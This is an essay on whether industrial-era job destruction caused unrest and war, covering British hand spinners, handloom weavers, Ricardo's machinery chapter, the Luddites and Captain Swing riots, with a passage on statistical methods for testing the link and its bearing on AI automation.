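# Industrial Job Loss, Shifts in Economic Power and Political Upheaval: The Historical Evidence and Its Bearing on AI

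## The claim and how it can be tested

Industrialisation is the shift of an economy from farming and handwork to machine production in factories. It began in Britain in the late eighteenth century and reached much of Europe, North America and Japan in the nineteenth. Communist revolutions, fascist governments, two world wars and famines that killed tens of millions followed, and many people believe industrialisation caused them. In a June 2017 CNBC interview reported by The Independent, Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, said, "The first technology revolution caused World War I." He added that the second caused World War II and that a third is now under way. A year later, the economic historian Joel Mokyr replied in *Scholar*, a short piece on the American news site Axios, that linking the First World War to technology in this way was "playing post hoc ergo propter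 hoc", that is, assuming one event caused another because it came earlier.

Mokyr conceded that steel, mass production, chemicals, engines and barbed wire changed how armies fought between 1871 and 1914, and he thought it beyond dispute that they made the war longer and worse. But he denied that new technology had caused a social upheaval that then caused the war. He said that wages were not flat before 1914, that several countries had begun to build welfare states, and that Europeans who lost out could emigrate freely. Ma's position was softer than his slogan. He repeated the slogan at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2018, as BigDATAwire (2018) reported, and again a year later. In Retail Gazette's *Alibaba’s Jack Ma warns technology could lead to next world war* (2019), however, he says that every new technology creates worries, and that worries create problems "if you do not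 manage them well". On that reading, new technology and bad government together cause war, which is a more defensible claim than the slogan.

Others have broadened the claim and applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). Taylor (2023), in *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat*, reported a London talk in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari grouped the mistakes of the Industrial Revolution with European imperialism, communism and Nazism as failed experiments, and doubted that humanity would survive another such round. The worry is greatest about advanced AI, meaning systems able to do most paid work. Mokyr's view of 1914 does not commit him to optimism about AI. In October 2025, the month he shared the Nobel prize in economics, he told Marketplace (2025), an American radio programme, that past technological change was slow enough for institutions to adjust, and that societies could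 be in trouble if change came very fast. The evidence comes from the past, about which Ma and Mokyr disagree more than they do about the future.

### The links in the chain

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks arguments about AI risk into steps, includes one speaker's version of the argument. The speaker says that AI automates repetitive work and lowers the marginal product of labour (what one more hour of work adds to output) so far that capitalism no longer provides for the median person. In this account, those left without support lose their stake in the system, and society moves toward revolution, authoritarian control and socialism.

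The historical claim has the same build, with a further step at the end:

1. Machines destroy work, or they move economic power from one country to another.
2. People lose their living, or a state comes under threat.
3. Politics turns violent.
4. Mass death follows.

The chain as a whole can fail even if each of these links usually holds, partly because the probabilities multiply. If each step followed the one before it seven times in ten, which would be a very strong regularity by the standards of social science, all four would follow from a new machine only about one time in four (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24).

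Another, less obvious reason is that the links may hold in different places. Suppose threshing machines put men out of work only near towns, where the men soon find jobs in workshops, and lost work leads to riots only in remote valleys, where no farmer has bought a machine. Then machines destroy jobs and job loss causes riots, but machines cause no riots. Even excellent data on each link separately would therefore not show whether machines cause riots.

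The third link also depends on how people respond to harm. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, leaving a bad situation, from voice, protesting against it. Mokyr's remark about free emigration concerns exit, since a ruined weaver who has left Silesia for New York is no longer there to riot. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) points out that riots in England were less frequent in the early 1800s, when real wages (wages after allowing for prices) had stalled, than later in the century, when they were growing strongly. This is evidence against any simple rule that hardship leads to violence. It does not show that machines caused none of the riots, because a national count combines places that had the machines with places that did not.

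Mass death can happen without violence. Amartya Sen's theory of famine is based on what he called entitlement, the food that a person can obtain by growing it, buying it, working for it or being given it. A labourer who loses their wages can starve even when the shops are full and there is no unrest.

### Job loss, slumps and power shifts

A labour-saving technology produces the same output with fewer hours of work. It causes unemployment if the people it displaces don't find other work. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes (1930) called this "technological unemployment" and defined it as the joblessness that follows when people discover ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it was a temporary phase of maladjustment.

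Keynes was writing in the middle of a slump, a general fall in output and demand, and slumps cause a different kind of unemployment from the kind machines cause. Skidelsky (2012) explains in *Labour's Paradise Lost* that Keynes's 1930 essay dealt with unemployment from machines, while his *General Theory* (1936) dealt with unemployment from temporary breakdowns of the economy. In principle, the two can be distinguished by total output, which falls in a slump but holds steady or rises when machines replace workers. The difference matters for the history of fascism because, if Hitler's voters were reacting to the slump that began in 1929, their votes are evidence about banking crises and collapsing demand, and only very indirectly about machines.

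In practice, job losses from technology and from recessions overlap. Keynes opened his 1930 essay by blaming both technical advance that was too fast for the labour market and a banking system that kept interest rates too high. Some of his contemporaries had the opposite worry about technology. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) note in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* that the economist Alvin Hansen feared in 1938 that growth was over because innovation had run dry. Firms also use slumps to cut jobs that machines have made unnecessary. According to The Economist, almost all the routine jobs that the United States has lost disappeared during downturns. When a worker is dismissed in a recession and never replaced, both the recession and technology may be responsible.

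Workers can lose out without losing their jobs. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, used that name for the decades of early British industrialisation when output per worker rose much faster than real wages. It refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the Manchester poor in the 1840s. On the figures Allen prefers, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, and real wages by 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900 wages grew faster, by 123 per cent against 90 per cent for output per worker. The economic historian Gregory Clark disputes the pause, holding that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen estimates, but Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing. If Allen is right, a grievance against machines could be reasonable even in a country with plenty of work.

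A power shift is a separate matter. It is a change in the relative economic and military strength of states, and it can happen without anyone being out of work. Two countries may both have full employment while one builds steelworks three times as fast as the other. The danger comes from a commitment problem, in which a party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to use that strength. A rising state may promise to leave its neighbour alone, but nothing will hold it to that promise in twenty years, when it has the larger army. The neighbour knows this and may prefer to fight now. I think Mokyr's answer to Ma is weakest here, if it is meant to cover every route from industry to war, because wages, welfare and emigration all concern the discontent of workers and do not bear on what the general staffs of Europe feared.

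The claim that industrialisation caused fascism could mean that it was enough by itself to produce fascism, or only that it contributed. Britain industrialised first and never had a fascist government, so industrialisation cannot have been enough by itself. It may still have contributed, meaning that fascism would have been less likely or weaker if the machines had come more slowly and everything else had stayed the same. Mokyr makes a similar distinction about the First World War, arguing that technology contributed to the number of deaths but did not cause the outbreak.

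### Three tests

Economists and historians can't observe the nineteenth century without steam engines, so they compare places that the machines reached to different degrees. In an invented example, 80 of 200 villages have built water-powered mills, and some of the 200 riot over the next few years.

The simplest test compares places with more and less exposure to the new technology. If 32 of 80 villages with mills riot, and 12 of 120 without, the rates are 40 and 10 per cent, a gap of 30 percentage points. *What history can teach us about AI backlash* (Wyler, 2026) describes a comparison of this sort by Bruno Caprettini and Joachim Voth, who found that the English farm riots of 1830 were more likely in parishes that had adopted threshing machines early.

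But villages with mills may differ from the others in more than their mills. Perhaps they were poorer to begin with, and poor villages riot anyway. Controlling for other causes means comparing like with like, in this case poor villages with poor villages:

| Villages | With a mill | Without a mill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 22 of 40 riot (55%) | 12 of 40 riot (30%) | 25 points |
| Better off | 10 of 40 riot (25%) | 0 of 80 riot (0%) | 25 points |
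| All | 32 of 80 riot (40%) | 12 of 120 riot (10%) | 30 points |

Five of the 30 points came from poverty. Regression lets statisticians separate out the effects of a dozen causes at once in this way, but only if someone has recorded those causes. Controlling for the wrong variable can also mislead. If the mills themselves cut wages, and the researcher controls for wages measured after the mills opened, the calculation removes the harm it was meant to detect.

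The real cases have many such rival causes. In Britain, the Napoleonic Wars and high tariffs on imported grain raised food prices in the same decades that machines spread, and The Economist blames those prices, rather than the machines, for most of workers' hardship. On that account, war would be a cause of the hardship, which is the reverse of Ma's order.

Suppose now that harsh landlords both build mills and provoke riots, and that no record of harshness survives. No amount of controlling will help. An instrumental variable may. This is something that changes the suspected cause but affects the outcome in no other way, so that a researcher can use it to separate cause from coincidence. Fast rivers will do for the mills, because a mill needs a strong current and no landlord, harsh or kind, chose the speed of the river. Say that 100 of the villages lie on fast rivers and 100 on slow ones.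 On the fast rivers 60 villages build mills and 26 riot. On the slow rivers 20 build mills and 18 riot. The fast rivers brought 40 extra mills and 8 extra riots, so the effect of a mill is

(26 − 18) ÷ (60 − 20) = 8 ÷ 40 = 0.20.

A mill raises a village's chance of a riot by 20 percentage points. The other ten points of the original gap came from poverty, the landlords and other things that made mill villages unusual.

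This estimate depends on rivers affecting riots only through mills. If fast rivers also flood and ruin harvests, and hungry people then riot, the eight extra riots are partly due to floods and the estimate is wrong. No statistic can settle whether this happened. That requires knowledge of the villages, and most disputes over instrumental variables are of this kind. The estimate also applies only to villages where the river determined whether a mill was built. Villages where a landlord would have built a mill on any stream could have reacted quite differently.

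### The episodes, 1770s to 1960s

The events that people cite on either side fall within about two centuries:

- **1770s to 1830s:** spinning machines in Britain take over the work of women who had spun yarn by hand.
- **1811 to 1816:** the Luddites, English textile workers, break machines.
- **1830 to 1832:** English farm labourers smash threshing machines in the Captain Swing riots.
- **1832 to 1949:** Britain widens the vote by stages, beginning with the Reform Act of 1832, while communists take power in Russia in 1917 and in China in 1949.
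- **1871 to 1918:** a newly united Germany industrialises quickly, and the First World War begins in 1914.
- **1922 to 1945:** Mussolini takes power in Italy in 1922 and Hitler in Germany in 1933, four years into the Great Depression; the Second World War follows in 1939.
- **1932 to 1961:** famines strike the Soviet Union in 1932–33, Bengal in 1943 and China from 1959 to 1961.

The evidence is uneven across the links, and it can be thin even for the first. Britain had no labour force survey, so no unemployment rate exists for the women who spun by hand, and Benjamin Schneider's 2026 study of them in Past & Present has to rely on estimates of how many spinners there were before and after the machines. Researchers can still compare thousands of English parishes, but there have been only two world wars. *If AI is normal technology history is not reassuring*, a LessWrong essay, argues that the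 agricultural and industrial revolutions both harmed most of the people who lived through them. It then concedes that, with so small a sample and so many differences, one's views about what is new this time can easily swamp the historical evidence. Researchers who study war can enlarge their sample by adding lesser wars and rivalries, but only if they assume that those resembled 1914.

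## How much work machines destroyed in industrial Britain

Britain mechanised first, and historians have argued longest about what machines did to its hand workers. The largest measured loss of work there was among women who spun yarn at home, and the usual wage statistics barely show it.

### Hand spinning

Until the 1770s almost all British yarn came from spinning wheels in cottages. The spinners were nearly all women and children, and employers paid them by the piece. Humphries and Schneider, two economic historians, think their colleagues overlooked the spinners partly because the work took place at home, on simple equipment. Women fitted it around the harvest and other farm jobs, and in some months it was the only paid work they could get.

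Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the British population, spun by hand around 1770 (*A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article in *Past & Present*). The historian Craig Muldrew had put the share in England nearer 10 per cent. On either estimate, spinning was probably the largest source of employment outside farming.

The machines that replaced hand spinning needed far less labour. According to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), hand spinners in the early 1700s needed more than 50,000 hours to turn 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn. Samuel Crompton's mule, which spun many threads at once, cut that to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. Wool and flax spinning was mechanised later. At the 1851 census the new textile factories employed under 1 per cent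 of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider concludes that about 7.5 per cent of the population would have had to find other work.

It is harder to say how many displaced workers failed to find other work. Nobody counted the unemployed, and an unemployment rate would have described their situation poorly anyway, because a woman who lost her spinning work might still earn money in August and have nothing to do in January.

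Schneider therefore collected more than 200 written sources and recorded what each reported about women's work in particular places. Three surveys are the most important. Arthur Young, a writer on farming, toured England around 1770 and found work for women widely available, with spinning in more than half of the places he described. Frederick Eden surveyed the condition of the poor in 1797 and found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. In 1834 a royal commission on the Poor Law, the system of parish relief for the destitute, sent questions to parishes all over the country. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women, 14 per cent reported none, and 19 per cent reported seasonal work. Some parishes were in both the first and last groups.

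Eden found only a handful of places in trouble by 1797. One might expect more, because Schneider dates the first effects on women to the 1780s in an earlier version of the study, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023). However, Eden covered fewer places than Young did, and most spinners of wool and flax still had their work.

Comparing 1770 with 1834 could also mislead if Young happened to visit prosperous villages and the commission heard mainly from poor ones, so Schneider looked at the places that appear in both surveys. Around 1770 all of them had work for women, and it was scarce or irregular in only one. By the 1830s half reported little or irregular work, and more than a fifth reported seasonal work. More than 40 per cent had spinning around 1770, and none reported it by the 1830s.

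Matching parishes removes the effect of fixed differences between places, such as soil or distance from a port, but not of changes that affected every place between the two dates. The population was growing about three times as fast as before 1770, so more women were looking for work, and farm prices had fallen from their wartime levels. The machines surely explain why spinning vanished from every matched parish, but they may not explain all of the shortage of other work. However, several parishes named the loss of spinning as a cause without being asked about it. The replies are also evidence against some historians' view that women left paid work because they preferred housework or leisure, since the parishes reported that there was little work available.

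Weaving probably absorbed the spinners displaced by machines in Lancashire, but there were too few new jobs for them in the country as a whole. J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whose 1919 history Acemoglu and Johnson quote, took the older view that expanding trade soon absorbed anyone the machines displaced, and used it to explain why workers stopped attacking spinning machines after the riots of 1779. Between 1780 and 1820 cotton weaving by hand gained about 200,000 workers, and in 1820 factory spinning employed about 115,000. If former spinners had taken every one of those jobs, fewer than half of the 700,000 would have had one. Many of the weavers were men, and most of the new work was in the north-west. In the 1820s the journalist William Cobbett found decay in the Cotswold villages that had once spun for the blanket makers of Witney.

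### The handloom weavers

Machine spinning made yarn cheap, which increased the demand for weavers and made them prosperous for a generation. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates that a Manchester weaver earned about as much as a building labourer in 1768, and two or three times as much at the peak of the boom in the early nineteenth century. By then about one British man in ten wove cotton.

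Allen argues that this prosperity led to the power loom. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman with no knowledge of machinery, spent about £30,000 on mechanical looms from the 1780s onwards and never built a profitable one. William Horrocks patented a better design in 1803. It was still slow, throwing the shuttle across the cloth 35 times a minute when averaged over the working day, against 65 for a good man at a handloom. But factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women to tend it for less than a weaver earned. A dressing machine, also patented in 1803, treated the yarn with flour paste beforehand, so that one woman could mind two looms.

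Allen finds that, at the prices of 1800 to 1814, a factory with both machines would have earned a 15 per cent return at 38 throws a minute, close to what Horrocks had achieved. If weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper, and the looms would have had to run at about 64 throws a minute to earn the same return. No one reached that speed until 1822. Ulster provides a rough check. Linen weavers there earned about a shilling a day, and employers kept them at handlooms through the 1840s, when power looms had already ruined the cotton weavers in Britain. Power looms spread in Ulster only after famine and emigration had pushed wages up. If Allen is right, employers install machines where pay is high, so pay is another way in which places with machines differ from places without them.

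In the series that Acemoglu and Johnson use, a handloom weaver's weekly earnings fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830, while those of cotton factory workers stayed at about 120 pence. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated that a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–25, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The weavers were petitioning for help at the time and had a motive to exaggerate, but the Hammonds found unsympathetic witnesses who described the same poverty.

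Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse in hand weavers' earnings to the power loom, but their own figures make this doubtful for the years before 1820. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. If each made twice as much cloth as a man at home, the looms of 1820 would have done the work of fewer than 30,000 weavers, when 240,000 people wove by hand. Yet most of the fall in earnings had already happened by then. Anyone could learn hand weaving quickly, and the trade had kept drawing people in, from 184,000 in 1806, so more weavers were competing for piecework as its price fell. The power loom had its large effect later, when there were at least 100,000 of them by 1833, running much faster, and they kept the depressed trade from ever recovering.

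Few handloom weavers left the trade before the 1830s. The historian David Landes attributed this to stubborn men who would not give up their independence for better pay under factory discipline. E. P. Thompson described the same motive more sympathetically in *The Making of the English Working Class*, where a weaver who entered the mill fell from being his own master to being a "hand". Acemoglu and Johnson accept some of this but stress that weavers had few other jobs to go to. Cotton factories had 126,000 workers in 1820 and preferred women and children, who cost less, and no other industry was booming. Weavers stayed at their looms and became poor, so an unemployment rate would not have counted most of them. By 1850 only about 43,000 remained.

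### Ricardo on machinery

The weavers' distress may have changed the mind of David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time. His *Principles*, published in 1817, did not mention harm from machines, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. He reasoned that an employer who needs fewer stocking-makers still has the capital that used to pay them, and will use it to hire people to make something else. In 1821 he added a chapter to the third edition that called this view a mistake.

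Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, imagines a capitalist with £20,000. Of this, £7,000 is in buildings and tools, and £13,000 is food and other necessities with which he pays his workers. Every year they produce necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves him a profit of £2,000 to live on. One year he sets half of them to building a machine. At the end of it he has:

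- £7,000 of buildings and tools, as before;
- a machine worth £7,500;
- necessities worth £7,500, of which he consumes £2,000.

The employer in Ricardo's example still owns £20,000 and still makes £2,000 a year. But he has only £5,500 left for wages, down from £13,000. The other £7,500 has gone into a machine, and the workers it used to pay have no employer. Ricardo had assumed that when a country's net income (its profits and rents) rises, its gross output rises too. In the example, profit stays at £2,000 while output, which supports the workers, falls from £15,000 to £7,500. Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machinery often harms them "is not founded on prejudice and error".

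Ricardo's example fits the cotton industry poorly. It depends on total output falling, but British imports of raw cotton rose more than elevenfold between the early 1790s and the early 1830s. Ricardo's fourth conclusion was that machines that do not reduce output leave every class better off. But the weavers lost in a way he did not describe, because the price of the cloth they were paid to make fell.

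Ricardo also hedged the chapter heavily. He wrote that he had supposed a sudden invention for the sake of clarity, whereas real ones come gradually and mostly use newly saved capital. He argued that cheaper goods would let capitalists save more and hire again, and that a country that discouraged machines would only drive its capital abroad. Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, remarks that Ricardo seemed to be on both sides of the question even within this chapter.

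It is uncertain why Ricardo changed his mind. He had rejected a similar argument when the economist John Barton made it in 1817. Acemoglu and Johnson think events persuaded him, since he entered Parliament in 1819, sat on its committee on the Poor Laws and was a member during the weavers' loudest protests. They concede that no one has found the decisive moment. In a letter of June 1821 he went further than in his book, writing that if machines could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour. AI forecasters often quote this remark.

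### Engels' pause

Ricardo expected the recovery to come from capitalists saving part of their profits and using the savings to hire workers. Allen explains Engels' pause, when wages lagged behind output, in much the same way. On his figures, the gap widened fastest early in the nineteenth century. Real wages did not grow from 1800 to 1830, while output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, while capital's share rose from 20 per cent to more than 40 per cent.

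In Allen's model, new technology makes each worker more productive only if there is more capital to go with it. In industrialising Britain neither could easily stand in for the other. He estimates that a 10 per cent rise in the cost of labour relative to capital would have led firms to use only about 2 per cent more capital per worker. Much investment went into houses and streets for people moving to towns, and each new town job needed its share. Capital was therefore scarce just when technology made it valuable, and its owners took the gain. New capital had to come out of their income, since household budgets show that workers on average saved nothing. Allen estimates that capitalists saved 19.6 per cent of their profits and landlords 13.8 per cent of their rents:

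investment ÷ national income = 0.196 × capital's share + 0.138 × land's share.

This gives about 7 per cent with his shares for 1770 (21.8 and 21.7 per cent) and about 9 per cent with those for 1840 (38.5 and 12.5 per cent). Rising inequality raised investment. By the middle of the century, enough capital had accumulated to make use of the technology, and wages began to rise as fast as output. This explanation does not depend on mass unemployment or on employers cheating.

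Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on power. Automation raises output per worker, but employers pay according to how much one more worker would add to output, and a machine that takes over workers' tasks can lower that amount. Wages recover when technology also creates new tasks for workers, which happened on a large scale in Britain only after about 1850. Until then, workers had little means of claiming a share of the gains. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law kept workers from bargaining together, while mill owners agreed not to hire workers who had left one another's mills.

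Other historians blame the wars and grain tariffs that made bread expensive (the Corn Laws, which lasted until 1846), a run of poor harvests and an enormous war debt. Allen sets the wars, harvests and tariffs aside because his model reproduces both the pause and the recovery without them. This shows that they aren't needed to explain the pattern, but they may still have contributed to it. The fall in land's share of income throughout the period is better evidence against expensive bread as the main cause, because expensive bread should have enriched landlords.

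### How long and how deep

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) makes the most damaging criticism of the pause. Nicholas Crafts, who co-wrote the output estimates that Allen used, recalculated Allen's 46 per cent rise in output per worker as 39 per cent. He then combined newer data on national output with Allen's own real wage series, and found that between 1770 and 1820 output per worker rose by 16 per cent and real wages by 12 per cent.

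Crafts also objects to how Allen measured labour's share of income. That share depends on what workers cost compared with the value of what they make, whereas a family's standard of living depends on what its wages buy, chiefly food and rent. The two diverged because British factories made cotton cloth, whose price was falling fast, while workers mostly bought bread. When Crafts adjusts wages for the prices of what Britain produced, labour's share hardly falls.

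| Year | Output per worker (1770 = 100) | Real wage, by what it bought (1770 = 100) | Labour's share, Allen (%) | Labour's share, Crafts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 56.5 | 61.0 |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 49.0 | 59.2 |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 44.4 | 60.2 |

Capital's share still rises on Crafts's figures, from 17 per cent to 31, but at the expense of landlords. This is a serious problem for Allen's model, because he fitted it to a labour share that was lower in 1860 than in 1770. If labour's share did not fall, the model explains a decline that did not happen. There is still a gap between output and wages, which was widest around 1840 and had mostly closed by 1850.

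Crafts thinks the real puzzle is how little effect the famous inventions had at first. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year before 1830, and in 1830 all the steam engines in Britain supplied only about 165,000 horsepower. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13 per cent of workers. He also thinks wages did rather well given the growth in population. On the pattern of earlier centuries, that growth should have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820, but they rose.

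More optimistic series show real earnings rising between 1780 and 1840 by 46.5 per cent (Gregory Clark) or 35 per cent (Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf), though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either to the series he uses. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster innovation, stresses large material gains after 1820 and blames earlier problems on war debt, bad weather and slow productivity growth. The point about gains is fair, since even the gloomier series in the table shows wages rising by 14 per cent between 1820 and 1840, but output per worker rose by 24 per cent.

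Schneider's spinners matter to this dispute because an average wage covers only people who earn one, so even better wage data would miss the income families lost when spinning work disappeared. Suppose a labourer earns 10 shillings a week and his wife and daughters earn 3 by spinning. His real wage rises by 12 per cent, Allen's estimate for 1780 to 1840, to 11.2 shillings, but the spinning stops. The family is then about 14 per cent poorer, although the wage index has risen. Allen acknowledges that the fraction of the population in work varied, but leaves this out of his model. In his later paper on the weavers, he writes that factory spinning caused the first large-scale technological unemployment, and that farm labourers' families who lost the wives' earnings turned from white bread and beef to potatoes and porridge.

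The evidence also counts against the belief, which Schneider attributes to Joel Mokyr among others, that technology has never caused large and lasting unemployment. Work became scarce in the 1780s and was still scarce in the 1830s, a period longer than most working lives. Acemoglu and Johnson's statement that there was no mass unemployment is at best true of the economy as a whole, where output and jobs were growing, but those jobs did little for women in rural Suffolk. Schneider cannot say how many women went without work, or how much of the shortage in 1834 would have existed without the machines. He also does not present spinning as typical. Few trades have employed so many people, and few have seen output per worker rise more than a hundredfold in seventy years.

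Mechanisation affected bootmakers differently from hand spinners. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study that traces bootmaking through more than 170 million census records from 1851 to 1911. As the trade mechanised, 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones appeared. Men who already made boots by hand rarely lost their jobs, and the craft shrank because young men stopped entering it. In hand spinning, the price of yarn fell for women already in the trade as well as for their daughters.

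## When job loss led to riots: Luddites and Captain Swing

Hand spinners lost more work to machines than any other group in industrial Britain, but they left little record of revolt. The famous machine breakers were the Luddites, textile workers in the Midlands and the north of England who rose in 1811, and the farm labourers who rioted in 1830 in the name of an imaginary Captain Swing. Both groups faced machines, unemployment and expensive food at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the rioting the machines caused. Historians have to judge the Luddites' motives from their letters and from which machines they smashed, but for Swing there is also evidence from nearly ten thousand parishes.

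### The Luddites

On 11 March 1811, stocking knitters from the villages around Nottingham marched into the town to complain to the hosiers, the merchants who employed them. Later that day a crowd in the village of Arnold smashed fifty or sixty knitting frames. More attacks followed, and by November hosiers were receiving threats signed by Ned Ludd, supposedly an apprentice who had once flattened the workings of his frame with a hammer.

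Randall (2006) explains in *‘Engines of Mischief’* that hosiers had long used wide frames to make pantaloons, and nobody objected. Knitters turned against the frames when hosiers used them to make flat cloth, which was cut up and sewn into cheap stockings. Women and half-trained apprentices could do this work, which pulled down everyone else's piece rates. At Bulwell in November, after a gunfight in which one of the attackers died, the knitters broke a hosier's wide frames and left his standard ones alone.

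Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot". The knitters worked in scattered villages, mostly on rented frames, and had no strike funds. Breaking a frame hurt the hosier who owned it and stopped anyone else from using it for lower pay. The tactic sometimes worked. In March 1811 the Nottingham hosiers recommended a return to the old prices, and the attacks died down until the autumn, when the agreement collapsed.

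In Yorkshire the rioters did want to get rid of a new machine, the shearing frame. Croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears, expected it to end their trade. By early April 1812 armed men with blackened faces had cleared the frames from most of the small workshops by smashing them or frightening the owners into taking them down. They could not do the same to the big mills. On 12 April soldiers and the owner, William Cartwright, drove off an attack on Rawfolds mill and fatally wounded two of the attackers. Two weeks later gunmen killed another mill owner, William Horsfall, as he rode home from market.

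In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds attacked power looms in the same weeks as they rioted over food prices and politics. Defenders of a mill at Middleton shot five attackers dead, and a crowd burned down a mill at Westhoughton that housed about 170 looms. Britain still had too few power looms for them to have caused much of the distress of 1812. The weavers attacked the looms because they expected, correctly, that the machines would take their work later.

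Much of the distress came from the war with Napoleon. From 1807 the government's Orders in Council blockaded ports under French control. The United States responded by closing its own ports to British ships in 1809, so the cotton and woollen trades lost one of their main markets. The harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor, and food prices rose while work was disappearing.

The workers also tried lawful means. Parliament had repealed the old apprenticeship rules in the woollen trades in 1809, and in 1812 the knitters collected over 10,000 signatures within days for a law to regulate their trade. The House of Lords rejected the bill. The government used force against the machine-breakers. Frame-breaking already carried up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony, and a new Act of early 1812 made it a capital crime. Nottingham's town clerk warned that this would backfire, because his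 informants refused to help send a neighbour to the gallows. Troops had more effect. Hobsbawm puts their number at 12,000, more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808, and with the militia there may have been 35,000. The authorities hanged many of the convicted men in January 1813, and only isolated attacks continued into 1816.

Historians disagree about how close Luddism came to revolution. E. P. Thompson thought it was always on the edge of one. Malcolm Thomis saw machine-breaking as a calculated policy with no real link to radical politics. John Dinwiddy found that trade disputes and radical plotting became entangled in the north, but late, and not in the Midlands. Randall's narrative fits Dinwiddy's view best. Once soldiers had made the northern mills too dangerous to attack, bands there turned to stealing weapons and, according to many reports, to secret military drilling.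 Repression therefore seems to have made the movement more political while destroying it.

### Captain Swing

After the war, machine-breaking moved to the farms. Nearly a third of a million discharged soldiers were looking for work in 1816 and 1817. In 1816, labourers in East Anglia broke threshing machines and the mole ploughs that saved labour in draining fields. In March 1822 they destroyed at least twenty threshing machines in four days around Diss in Norfolk.

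Threshing, which loosens grain from its husk, could provide as much as half of a labourer's winter income. Labourers did it in the barn with a flail, a jointed stick swung overhead. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but the early models were expensive and unreliable, and farmers widely adopted the machines only after 1810. Horse-powered machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold.

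The Swing riots began on 24 August 1830, when some two dozen men broke a machine near Elham in Kent. According to Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they spread because a court gave the first machine-breakers only four days in gaol, when it could have transported them for seven years, and labourers elsewhere took this as approval. The rioters burned barns and ricks, sent threatening letters signed "Swing", and demanded higher wages, more generous poor relief and lower tithes (the levy that farmers paid to the Church). Some farmers helped them, hoping that their own tithes would fall. Later courts were harsher. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, who wrote the standard history of the riots, counted 19 executions and 505 people transported.

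Griffin doubts that machine-breakers were usually reacting to a new machine. In West Sussex they attacked threshing machines almost forty years after the first one arrived. The big waves of machine-breaking came in 1811, 1816, 1826 and 1830, all bad years for trade. Hans-Joachim Voth, an economic historian, accepts part of this. He told the American Economic Association that riots are like wildfires, in that someone will always throw a match and the question is why the forest was dry. Several conditions made unrest more likely in 1830. The summer had been wet and the harvest poor, revolutions had just broken out in France and Belgium, Irish immigrants were competing for work, and landowners had enclosed much of the common land where labourers used to keep a cow.

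### Machines and riots in 9,674 parishes

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to separate the effect of threshing machines from these other causes. They used court records and newspapers to count more than 3,000 riots and other incidents by parish for 1830 to 1832. No list of threshing machines existed, so they made one. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, published between 1800 and July 1830, for the phrase "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. Some offered a farm for sale or lease with its machine, and others came from manufacturers who named their customers. They found more machines in county surveys of farming.

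Only about 5 per cent of the 9,674 parishes had a recorded machine. Of those, 26.1 per cent had at least one riot, nearly double the 13.6 per cent among the rest. But because so few parishes had a recorded machine, these percentages imply that about 1,250 of the roughly 1,380 parishes with riots had no recorded machine.

The gap could also have arisen without the machines causing anything. Caprettini and Voth controlled for population density, the share of workers in farming, the ratio of men to women, the region, and the distance to Elham and to the nearest town with a newspaper. Each recorded machine was still associated with about 0.35 more riots. They had too little data to control for discontent with poor relief or for Irish immigration. They calculated that unmeasured causes would have to be a little over half as strong as the ones they controlled for to make the result statistically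 insignificant. They consider this a high bar, but it is not obviously one, given what they could not measure.

They suspected, however, that 0.35 was too low. Farmers who feared a riot may have decided against buying a machine, leaving the angriest parishes with none, and many machines were never advertised. To correct for both problems, they used soil as an instrumental variable, like river speed in the earlier example of the invented mills. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, since oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand. Most British clay is wet and hard to work, so farmers preferred to sow wheat on lighter land. Parishes with more clay should therefore have had fewer machines, and farmers could not control how much clay their parish had.

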